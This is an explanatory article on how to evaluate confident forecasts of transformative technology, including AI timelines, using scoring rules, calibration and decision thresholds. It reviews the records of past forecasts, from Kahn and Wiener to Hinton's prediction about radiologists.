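# Judging confident near-term forecasts of transformative technology, and when such forecasts matter for decisions

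## How a forecast is scored and when it can change a decision

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines will be able to do or how widely people will use them. Governments and companies use these forecasts to plan research, investment and regulation. Most concern gradual change, such as changes in battery prices over the next ten years. Fewer concern transformative technology, which changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that fits this description, although authors set the threshold differently.

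Confident forecasts with near dates have a long history in AI. In 1958 the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing (the mailing-list post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* quotes them). A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They named their scenario after the year they then thought most likely. In November 2026 some of the same people forecast that AI research will probably be automated in 2027.

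People have to judge such a forecast before its date arrives, because by then it is too late to prepare. Even if the date passes, the technology may still arrive later. A forecast can also be right without changing what anyone should do. Meteorologists and physicians dealt with versions of these problems decades ago, and most of the tools for handling them come from their work.

### The four parts of a forecast

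A forecast that someone can later grade states what will happen, by when, with what probability, and under what conditions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) states all four in one sentence, forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is likely to appear during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The paper defines SAR as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

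The first part of the sentence gives the forecast a resolution criterion, the stated observation that will settle whether it came true. Without it, the sentence would predict only that something important will happen in AI in 2027, and almost any year's news would fit. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complained that people with confident opinions tend to avoid such criteria. They will say that AI can never reason, which nobody can refute, but not that AI will never beat a human at Go. Good criteria are also hard to write. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, reports that a colleague knows of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Even the SAR criterion requires judgment, because it describes a choice that no company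 is likely to face in that form. The grader will have to infer the answer from how much a company's research still depends on its human staff.

A forecast that SAR will arrive can never fail if it gives no date, because SAR may still come later. For example, Simon and Newell's chess forecast set a limit of ten years, so it had failed by the end of 1968. Without that limit, it would have counted as a success from 1997.

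The probability is the part of a forecast that people most often leave out. A forecast that SAR "could" arrive in 2027 seems right if SAR arrives that year, but isn't counted as wrong if it doesn't. "Likely" is better because it means more than 50%, but it covers both 55% and 95%, and a forecaster who said 95% and was wrong has made a much larger error than one who said 55%.

A forecast's conditions determine which outcomes count in scoring it. Suppose governments halt the largest AI projects in early 2027 and SAR does not arrive. If the forecast stated no conditions, a critic will record a miss, the forecaster will blame the halt, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, had a mild version of this problem. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had not been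 clear about whether their dates allowed for government intervention. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, while some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. Their forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

Stating a condition can leave a forecast unscored, though. Sempere points out that a high estimate of some danger may lead people to act against it, and then a forecast that assumed no action never resolves, even if it was an excellent warning.

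### Median, mode and the long tail

A careful forecaster of a technology's arrival gives a range of possible dates, with a probability for each. People in AI usually call this a timeline. The table below shows an invented example, dated the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 16% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
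| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031 | 7% | 57% |
| 2032 | 5% | 62% |
| 2033–2040 | 18% | 80% |
| 2041–2060 | 12% | 92% |
| After 2060, or never | 8% | – |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, here the end of 2030. The two differ because the distribution has a long right tail. A technology cannot arrive earlier than now, but it can be late by any amount, and every unforeseen obstacle delays it further. So this forecaster can truthfully name 2028 as the most likely year while giving only a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2028.

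Confusing a forecast's mode with its median can make forecasters appear to have changed their minds when they haven't, or exaggerate a real change. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, that had compared the group's old mode of 2027 with the output of its new model run with median settings. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, did move his median for AGI later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. But the delay looks about a year longer than it was if it is measured from the old mode.

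A median can also move later without any new reason for doubt. If the technology doesn't arrive in 2027 or 2028, the forecaster in the table removes the 28% probability assigned to those years and scales up the rest. The new median falls in late 2033, nearly three years later than before, although only two years have passed and the forecaster has learned only that the technology is not here yet. To an outsider, this looks like someone who keeps changing the forecast to avoid being wrong. Recording the whole distribution at the start is useful because it lets others check whether the new median follows from the original forecast.

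### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 60%, and it does not happen. Both leaned the wrong way, but the first was further off. The usual measure of this error is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

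- The 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.
- The 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

If the event had happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.16, so the bolder forecaster would have scored better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The score goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from issuing whatever forecast would earn the best marks in place of what they believed. Under his rule honesty earns the best marks. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and states *f*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*², which works out to (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is out of the forecaster's hands, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *q*. So a person who believes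 60% and states it expects 0.24, while the same person claiming 90% in order to sound decisive expects 0.33. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double these figures.)

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier also checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. When the forecaster put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The forecaster had some ability to tell when rain was more likely, but the high probabilities were much too high.

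A single forecast cannot show whether someone is calibrated, since one in ten of a good forecaster's 90% forecasts should turn out wrong. Calibration is even harder to judge when the events are rare. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. A forecaster who correctly says 2% every year scores slightly worse in each quiet year than a colleague who says 0%. Over fifty years with one catastrophe, the forecaster's total is about 0.98 and the colleague's is 1.00, where lower is better. For most of that time, the colleague has the better record despite using the wrong model. Forecasts of transformative technology have the same problem, so forecasters look for many smaller predictions that resolve along the way.

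Carlini found a way to detect overconfidence before any of the answers were known. In November 2024 he asked readers of his website about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030, on topics from laundry robots to the market value of the leading AI companies. Half were yes-or-no questions, which readers answered with a probability. For the other half, readers gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true value. In one of these, they estimated what share of human participants the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. A reader with no idea could have answered 0 to 100%, which was certain to contain the true value.

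Hardly anyone was that cautious. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that the ranges on the programming question were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it was. If the readers were calibrated, about nine in ten should contain it. One such question would be weak evidence, because sensible forecasters can all be surprised by the same outcome, but Carlini saw overconfidence on every question. The sample is a weak one for judging experts, since it consists of whoever read the website and chose to answer. However, these readers were interested in the subject and had just read an appeal for calibrated predictions. Carlini worries about overconfidence both in people who expect AI to take everyone's job and in those who think it is a passing fad.

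A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of the same kind. If it rained on 3 of the last 10 similar days, the base rate of rain is 30%.

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes the base rate. In Sempere's example, a would-be founder could look at all startups, all new businesses or only friends' startups, and would get a different rate from each. Forecasters have therefore worked out rules for choosing a reference class.

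A forecaster also has to beat the base rate. Brier printed ten daily rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those days. Saying 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.095, because the forecaster could tell the wet days from the dry ones. Calibration alone is therefore a modest achievement, and a useful forecaster also has to move away from the base rate in the right cases.

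### When a forecast can change a decision

In *What makes a good prophecy?*, the economist Tim Harford (2024) recalls being asked at a conference for a forecast as good as the previous keynote speaker's. That speaker, a scientist, had warned in the autumn of 2019 of a deadly global pandemic. Harford asked the questioner whether he had done anything differently because of the warning, though Harford knew the answer was no. He concludes that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a forecast to be useful.

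Meteorologists routinely distinguish a forecast's quality from its value. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, defined quality as the match between a forecast and what happened, and value as the benefit decision makers get from using it. (His third kind of goodness, consistency, is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster really believes.) The World Meteorological Organization's guide to forecast verification, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, gives a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality with little value. The guide also describes a model that predicts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots, which scores badly but may greatly help the person writing the public forecast.

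Medicine has an exact rule for when new information can change a decision. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out when a physician should treat a patient, order a test first, or do neither. The rule uses a decision threshold, the probability at which the best choice switches from one option to another. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a textbook chapter on the same method, applies it to a patient whose chest pain gives a 90% probability of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test would raise that to 98%, and a normal one would lower it to 76%. Most physicians' threshold for starting treatment is well below 76%, so the test, though informative, can't change the decision to treat.

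The same reasoning works for a technology's date. Suppose a foundation can afford one of two plans. Plan A is a crash programme that pays off quickly. Plan B trains a generation of specialists and needs longer. Their value depends on when the technology arrives, in whatever units the foundation uses to measure success:

| | Arrives by 2030 | Arrives later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 4 |
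| Plan B | 2 | 12 |

If *p* is the probability of arrival by 2030, plan A has an expected value of 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 6*p*. Plan B has an expected value of 2*p* + 12(1 − *p*), or 12 − 10*p*. The two are equal when 16*p* = 8, so the decision threshold is 50%.

| Probability of arrival by 2030 | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 11 | B |
| 30% | 5.8 | 9 | B |
| 40% | 6.4 | 8 | B |
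| 50% | 7 | 7 | either |
| 60% | 7.6 | 6 | A |

Forecasters who put the probability of early arrival at 10%, 30% and 40% disagree a good deal, since the highest estimate is four times the lowest. But all of them should choose plan B, so the foundation doesn't need to resolve their disagreement before deciding.

The threshold is 50% here only because the two mistakes are equally bad, since the wrong plan loses 8 whether the technology comes early or late. When one mistake is much worse than the other, the threshold is far from 50%. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* reports that many physicians would treat a suspected blood clot in the lung at a probability of only 5 to 10% if the patient could not safely have the definitive test. That threshold is right if missing a clot is between 9 and 19 times as bad as treating a patient who has none. Similarly, a person who gives transformative AI a 10% chance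 of arriving soon may have good reason to prepare for it now if being unprepared would be much worse than preparing unnecessarily.

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Suppose the foundation estimates a 30% chance that the technology comes early, so it would pick plan B and expect 9. If it could learn the true date first, it would switch to plan A and get 10 if the technology comes early, and keep plan B and get 12 otherwise. The expected value is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 12 = 11.4. Knowing the date adds 2.4, which is the most any forecast could be worth to this foundation.

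Imperfect evidence is valuable here only if it could change which plan the foundation picks. If a new argument moves the estimate from 30% to 40%, the foundation still picks plan B and has gained nothing. (Plan B's expected value falls from 9 to 8 because the forecast has changed, but it is still the better plan.) A study that will move the estimate to either 20% or 40% is also worth nothing, however well it is done. But suppose a study has a one-in-four chance of raising the estimate to 75% and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 15%. The average is still 30%, but the first result would lead the foundation to pick plan A. The expected value with the study is 0.25 × 8.5 + 0.75 × 10.5 = 10, compared with 9 without it, so the study is worth 1.

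All this assumes a choice between two fixed plans. A government dividing a budget can shift a little money with every change in the estimate, so its best budget at 30% differs from its best budget at 40%. Adding a third plan can also change which choice is best. If the foundation finds a mixed plan worth 8 whether the technology comes early or late, that plan is best for anyone whose estimate is between 40% and about 67%.

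Mixed plans are most useful when people's estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, as they did in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues thought an SAR in 2027 likely, while the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the probability not far under 50%. Given only two plans and a threshold of 50%, they would choose differently. If a mixed plan like the foundation's were also available, someone with an estimate of 45% and someone with an estimate of 60% would both choose it. Mowshowitz similarly advises against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if nothing decisive happens that year.

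## "The Year 2000" and the record of long-range technology forecasts

A base rate for technology forecasts has to come from forecasts whose dates have passed. Researchers have several times studied *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Kahn became famous as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the US Air Force's research organisation, and then co-founded the Hudson Institute, which produced the work behind the book.

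### How a panel graded the list

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, gave the list to eight experts with backgrounds in industry and universities, who each rated every forecast on a five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for "just wrong" and 5 for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, so each 3 had to be offset by a 1 from another expert. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard.

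The experts gave the highest marks to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave the lowest to human hibernation (which appears twice, for days and for months), mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based missile defence. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

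Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including aerospace, defence, health and materials. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with about half or less in every other field.

Albright's explanation is that computing and communications equipment was already becoming more capable and cheaper in 1967, and kept doing so. Falling costs also made innovation cheaper, so more people could learn the technology and contribute to it, which sustained the trend. This fits the list, but Albright proposed it after seeing which field had done well, and it rests on one book. Other fields had trends too. The economist John Kay points out that someone projecting the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines in 1966 would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. A forecaster in 1967 needed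 to know which trends would last, and there is no way to learn that from the list.

A forecaster can be right that a trend will continue and still be wrong about its effects. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, gives the example of Patrick Dixon. In 1998 Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price, but people did not respond by getting huge numbers of lines.

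### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepted the panel's grades and examined how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their forecasts. They wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these ...". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive, or that they thought most had a good chance of arriving, perhaps 65 to 90% each.

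Muehlhauser favours the bolder reading because the book follows the main list with a shorter one of 25 "less likely" items, which Kahn and Wiener call even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than that, each item had a probability above 83%.

Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading. If they gave each item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their average Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. At 65% per item, the bottom of the milder range, it would have been 0.29. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance.

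It is harder to judge whether 45% is a good hit rate. Muehlhauser notes that nobody in 1967 asked other experts to estimate the chances of the same 100 items, so there is nothing to compare it with. The book also disclaims any attempt to predict a "particular aspect of the future", though Muehlhauser thinks this applies to its broad scenarios and not to the list.

### The Bryce audit

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-making organisation where Muehlhauser worked, commissioned a broader record from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. Open Philanthropy asked for at least 400 graded forecasts and chose 17 documents from 1964 to 2000 that looked ten or more years ahead, including *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth*, United Nations population projections and two NASA studies.

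For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), analysts extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, after dropping another document that only cited other people's forecasts. Eight of the forecasts were unusable. The analysts established what had happened for 435 of the rest, usually from two or more sources, then removed 12 with extreme timing errors, which left 423 for the statistical tests.

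Fixed definitions kept the grading consistent. "Soon" meant within one to five years, and "likely" meant that the event would happen. Sentences with "may" or "could" did not count as forecasts. The analysts allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length on either side of its date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Documents |
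|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert judgement | 61 | 16% | 1 |

(The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.) Success rates by field were 41% in demographics, 40% in natural resources, 37% in technology, about 30% in energy and the environment, and 18% in economics.

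Trend analysis beat expert judgement by more than chance would plausibly explain, which fits Albright's explanation. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the gap may reflect that study rather than expert judgement in general. Some of the study's forecasts were strange. One was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka, a weapon of that kind, dates from 1942.

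Mullins concludes that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. The figures support this for trends, models and scenarios, but not for expert judgement, which had a success rate below 21%. The statistical test checked whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, so a method could pass without being any better than guessing.

Success rates were similar at every horizon (34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years), but ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, while the longest ones had a much smaller advantage. This is because the 30% rule gives a ten-year forecast a window seven years wide and a 33-year forecast a window about 21 years wide. The audit's guesser, who assumes that the event is equally likely to come in any of 59 years, would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and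 35% of the time at 33 years.

*The Year 2000* itself got 12 of its 32 forecasts right, or 37.5%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Albright's 45%, because the 32 include forecasts about population and the labour force, and Bryce counted an event as a failure if it came much too early. For example, if an innovation that Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000 had arrived in 1975, Albright's panel would have counted the forecast as a success, but Bryce would have counted it as a failure.

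### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists' record

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* responded with new grades for predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of their genre and are famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The research group Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction and graded the predictions in it. The table covers the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

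| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving out the third group | Hit rate, counting it as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two in the air. Karnofsky finds Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor. Arb's own verdict, in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), is that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

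Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that the choice of people would not depend on their results. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to grade. Of the others, Luu judged 7% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions correct, 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10% of Dixon's. Luu thinks they did badly because they applied one big idea, such as ever-faster exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially. People with deep knowledge of their field did better. The programmer Steve Yegge, for example, got about half of nine predictions right. That comparison is weaker because Luu picked Yegge from memory as someone with a good record.

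Part of the gap between Karnofsky's figures and Luu's comes from how they treat predictions that nearly came true. Kurzweil predicted that telephones would translate between speakers of different languages in the early 2000s. Luu marks this as wrong, because such translation was hopeless in 2010 and in 2022 was only good enough to help a tourist get around. A more lenient grader could call it a near miss, since the technology was on its way. Karnofsky's method excludes near misses from the calculation, so they don't lower the hit rate. Giving them half credit would raise a poor record slightly, and a grader who ignored the date would count the translation prediction as a full success.

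These choices add up over a whole list. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and found that 4 of the 59 predictions that could be rated were correct.

Luu's strictness also produces odd results. Volunteers had rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 on a scale from true to false, and Karnofsky's source reported that 12% of the ratings were "true". Luu objects that this counts ratings rather than predictions, and that only 3 of the 105 predictions come out as "true" when the ratings for each are averaged. But averaging pulls results towards the middle of the scale, so it reduces the share of "false" results as well as "true" ones. Only 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) come out as "false" when averaged, whereas 52% of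 the individual ratings were "false".

The difficulty of the predictions also matters. Arb rated it by how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. On the harder ones, Clarke got 14 of 24 right and Asimov 10 of 21, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. Luu found that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly safe predictions, such as that no economic collapse would stop growth. Those successes are poor evidence for the theory of accelerating progress behind his bolder claims.

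The two also disagree about what the record has to show. Karnofsky thinks past forecasters were overconfident, but he considers a hit rate near 50% on difficult questions high enough to take a forecast of transformative AI seriously. Luu objects that recent AI forecasts may not be right half the time either, because adding probabilities and long models to a guess doesn't make it more accurate. Luu points out that the result of one influential model depended heavily on an assumption about future computing costs that nobody with deep knowledge of chips had made.

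### Knowing what is possible and knowing when

In an earlier post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impression from reading many old predictions. He thought futurists had been much better than educated opinion at foreseeing what would become technically feasible, but often too optimistic about dates and poor at predicting social consequences or which products would sell.

Arb's grades support the claim about social consequences. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from those about its interaction with the economy or culture. Asimov got 73% of the first kind right and 32% of the second, Clarke 51% and 40%, and Heinlein 41% and 19%. All three did better on the first kind, although Asimov's 73% is only 11 out of 15. The grades can't test the claim about dates, because most of the predictions had no date and Arb assigned those the average horizon of the same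 author's dated predictions.

In the Bryce audit, Mullins found that forecasts were equally likely to be too early and too late, which seems to contradict Muehlhauser on optimism. But the analysts could measure timing errors only for events that had happened. Among the expert forecasts, 19 events had happened, on average about six years sooner than predicted. Another 39 had no arrival date, so the average excludes them, however late they turn out to be.

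The audit also suggests how many failures were failures of timing alone. Of the 423 forecasts, 152 succeeded. Another 84 described events that did happen, but outside the allowed window. The remaining 187 had not come true at all. So about 31% of the failures were right about the event and wrong about the date. That is a substantial share, but it doesn't support the generous view that futurists are usually right in the end. (The figures cover economics and population as well as technology, and some of the 187 may yet come true.)

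Some predictions keep getting postponed. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. By 2016, 15 years later, the predicted date had moved 18 years, from 2011 to 2029. A grader who accepts "right but early" could never mark this forecast wrong.

### Predictions about AI

Herbert Simon's chess forecast with Newell failed in 1968. In 1965 he had made a much broader forecast in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can, but no machine came close to that in 1985.

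Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, studied 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years later. The predictions contradicted one another so much that most of them had to be wrong, whatever the true date. Armstrong and Sotala could therefore show that the group was unreliable even though many of the predicted dates still lay ahead. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

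Shorter-range forecasts about AI have a more detailed record. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions. In the latest batch of 10, only 2 were hits and 5 were partly right, so that year's score depends heavily on how one counts the partly right ones.

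The report grades its own predictions, but it publishes a reason for each verdict and leaves the original wording unchanged. Through the 2024 edition, with half credit for partial hits, predictions about what companies would do scored highest, at 75%. Research predictions scored 63%, and those about investment and geopolitics scored lowest, at 38% each. The report attributes most of its misses to timing. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the US-China trade war within a year. That did not happen, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls.

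Forecasters can raise or lower their hit rate by choosing easier or harder questions, so a 48% hit rate over one year and Albright's 45% over 33 years don't show that the distant future is as easy to predict as the next twelve months. The State of AI Report deliberately predicts unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but be of little use. A hit rate without stated probabilities is therefore weak evidence of skill.

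### From a track record to a single forecast

People who cite famous predictions usually have a biased sample. Critics remember Simon's 1965 forecast because it was so wrong, and futurists advertise the forecasts they got right. Luu observes that someone who makes 500 predictions with 4% accuracy still has 20 successes to cite. Albright avoided this problem by grading a complete list. Choosing forecasters by a rule unrelated to their accuracy also helps, although a sample of famous forecasters may still leave out some whose ideas aged badly.

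Even a complete list of forecasts may contain less evidence than it appears to. Forecasts in one book share assumptions, and if an assumption fails, many forecasts fail together. Kurzweil's faith in accelerating growth, for example, affected his predictions about medicine, computing and the economy. If the outcomes of *n* forecasts have an average correlation of *r*, the forecasts carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, a number statisticians call the effective sample size. For 100 forecasts with a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 9, which widens the margin of error around a hit rate of 45% from roughly 10 percentage points to more than 30.

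In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it is hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts, since most were imprecise and few came with probabilities. Mullins tried to use forecasts' method, field and time horizon to predict which would succeed, but found no model that met the strict standard of explaining at least 80% of the variation in the results.

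The remaining difficulty is choosing a reference class. Someone judging a forecast that AI research will be automated in 2027 could compare it with past forecasts of human-level AI, which have all failed when their dates passed. But the same is true of forecasts of any technology that has not yet arrived, and it was true of forecasts of a computer chess champion until 1997. Another option is the State of AI Report's one-year predictions about research. Of these, 9 out of 16 came fully true, but most of them described much smaller changes than automating AI research.

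The record is more useful for judging confidence than for predicting when a technology will arrive. Kahn and Wiener were far too confident in their list, since fewer than half the items on it arrived in time. A forecaster who gives an ambitious technology a 90% chance by a stated year therefore needs evidence specific to that technology, such as a measured trend and a reason to expect it to continue. These hit rates give little reason to reject a forecast of 55%, which is a much weaker claim.

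## Radiologists and driverless cars: what a missed date shows

Someone checking a long list of forecasts, like the one in *The Year 2000*, can count a missed date as a failure and move on. Someone following a single technology still has to decide what to believe after the miss, because the technology may be only a little late or may never come. Two famous forecasts of the 2010s, that AI would outperform radiologists and that cars would drive themselves, have passed their dates.

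### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made his forecast in Toronto in 2016, at an event the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference. The fullest wording is in *Is the singularity near*, an essay by a mostly retired radiologist. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might be ten, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already".

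AuntMinnie's *AI will bring doctors and machines together in radiology* dates the statement to October 2016, so the five-year deadline was October 2021 and the ten-year deadline October 2026. The forecast had a date and a probability close to certainty, but it lacked a resolution criterion, because "do better than radiologists" could refer to one disease or to everything a radiologist might see on a scan.

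The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription. The prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images was within Hinton's expertise, but the prescription to stop training radiologists also depended on matters outside it, such as what else radiologists do. In a June interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans after about five years. That is a stronger claim than the one he made on stage, because a hospital can have software that reads scans better than its doctors and still have to use the doctors to read them.

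### What image-reading AI could do by 2026

The prediction came true almost at once for single diseases. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of them looked for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens to cover a small part of a day's work. The models' accuracy could also drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals.

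In September 2026, a few weeks before the ten-year limit, Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, and its partners published RADAR in *Science*. The model checks abdominal CT scans for 146 findings in 18 organs at once. According to the developers' summary, *RADAR*, they trained it on more than 400,000 examinations and the doctors' reports on them, so nobody had to mark up the images by hand. They gave scans from 300 patients to the model and to 26 radiologists, and the model did better on average than 23 of the radiologists. A report by 澎湃新闻, *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), adds that 11 of the 26 were senior, including the three who did slightly better than the model. Gans, commenting on Mousa's article, had described AI that could diagnose an image without being told what to look for as "far, far away".

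RADAR covers one region of the body and one type of scan, and radiologists also use the patient's history and laboratory results. Qazinform's *Alibaba's AI detects cancer from CT scans* reports that DAMO Academy intends the model only for research until it has done further studies.

General-purpose models have improved quickly but started from a lower level. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested radiologists, trainees and AI models on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Soon afterwards, the same team reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that the newer model had reached 57%. The team's second version of the test has 200 cases and also scores whether a model indicates when a case is beyond its ability. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points on this version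 and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

AI can also detect cancers that radiologists miss. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) describes a Mayo Clinic model that identified 73% of patients with a pancreatic cancer not yet visible on the scan, typically more than a year before diagnosis, while radiologists identified 39%. However, the model wrongly flagged roughly one in eight healthy people in one further group of patients and one in five in another. Because this cancer is rare, most of the model's alarms in the general population would be false.

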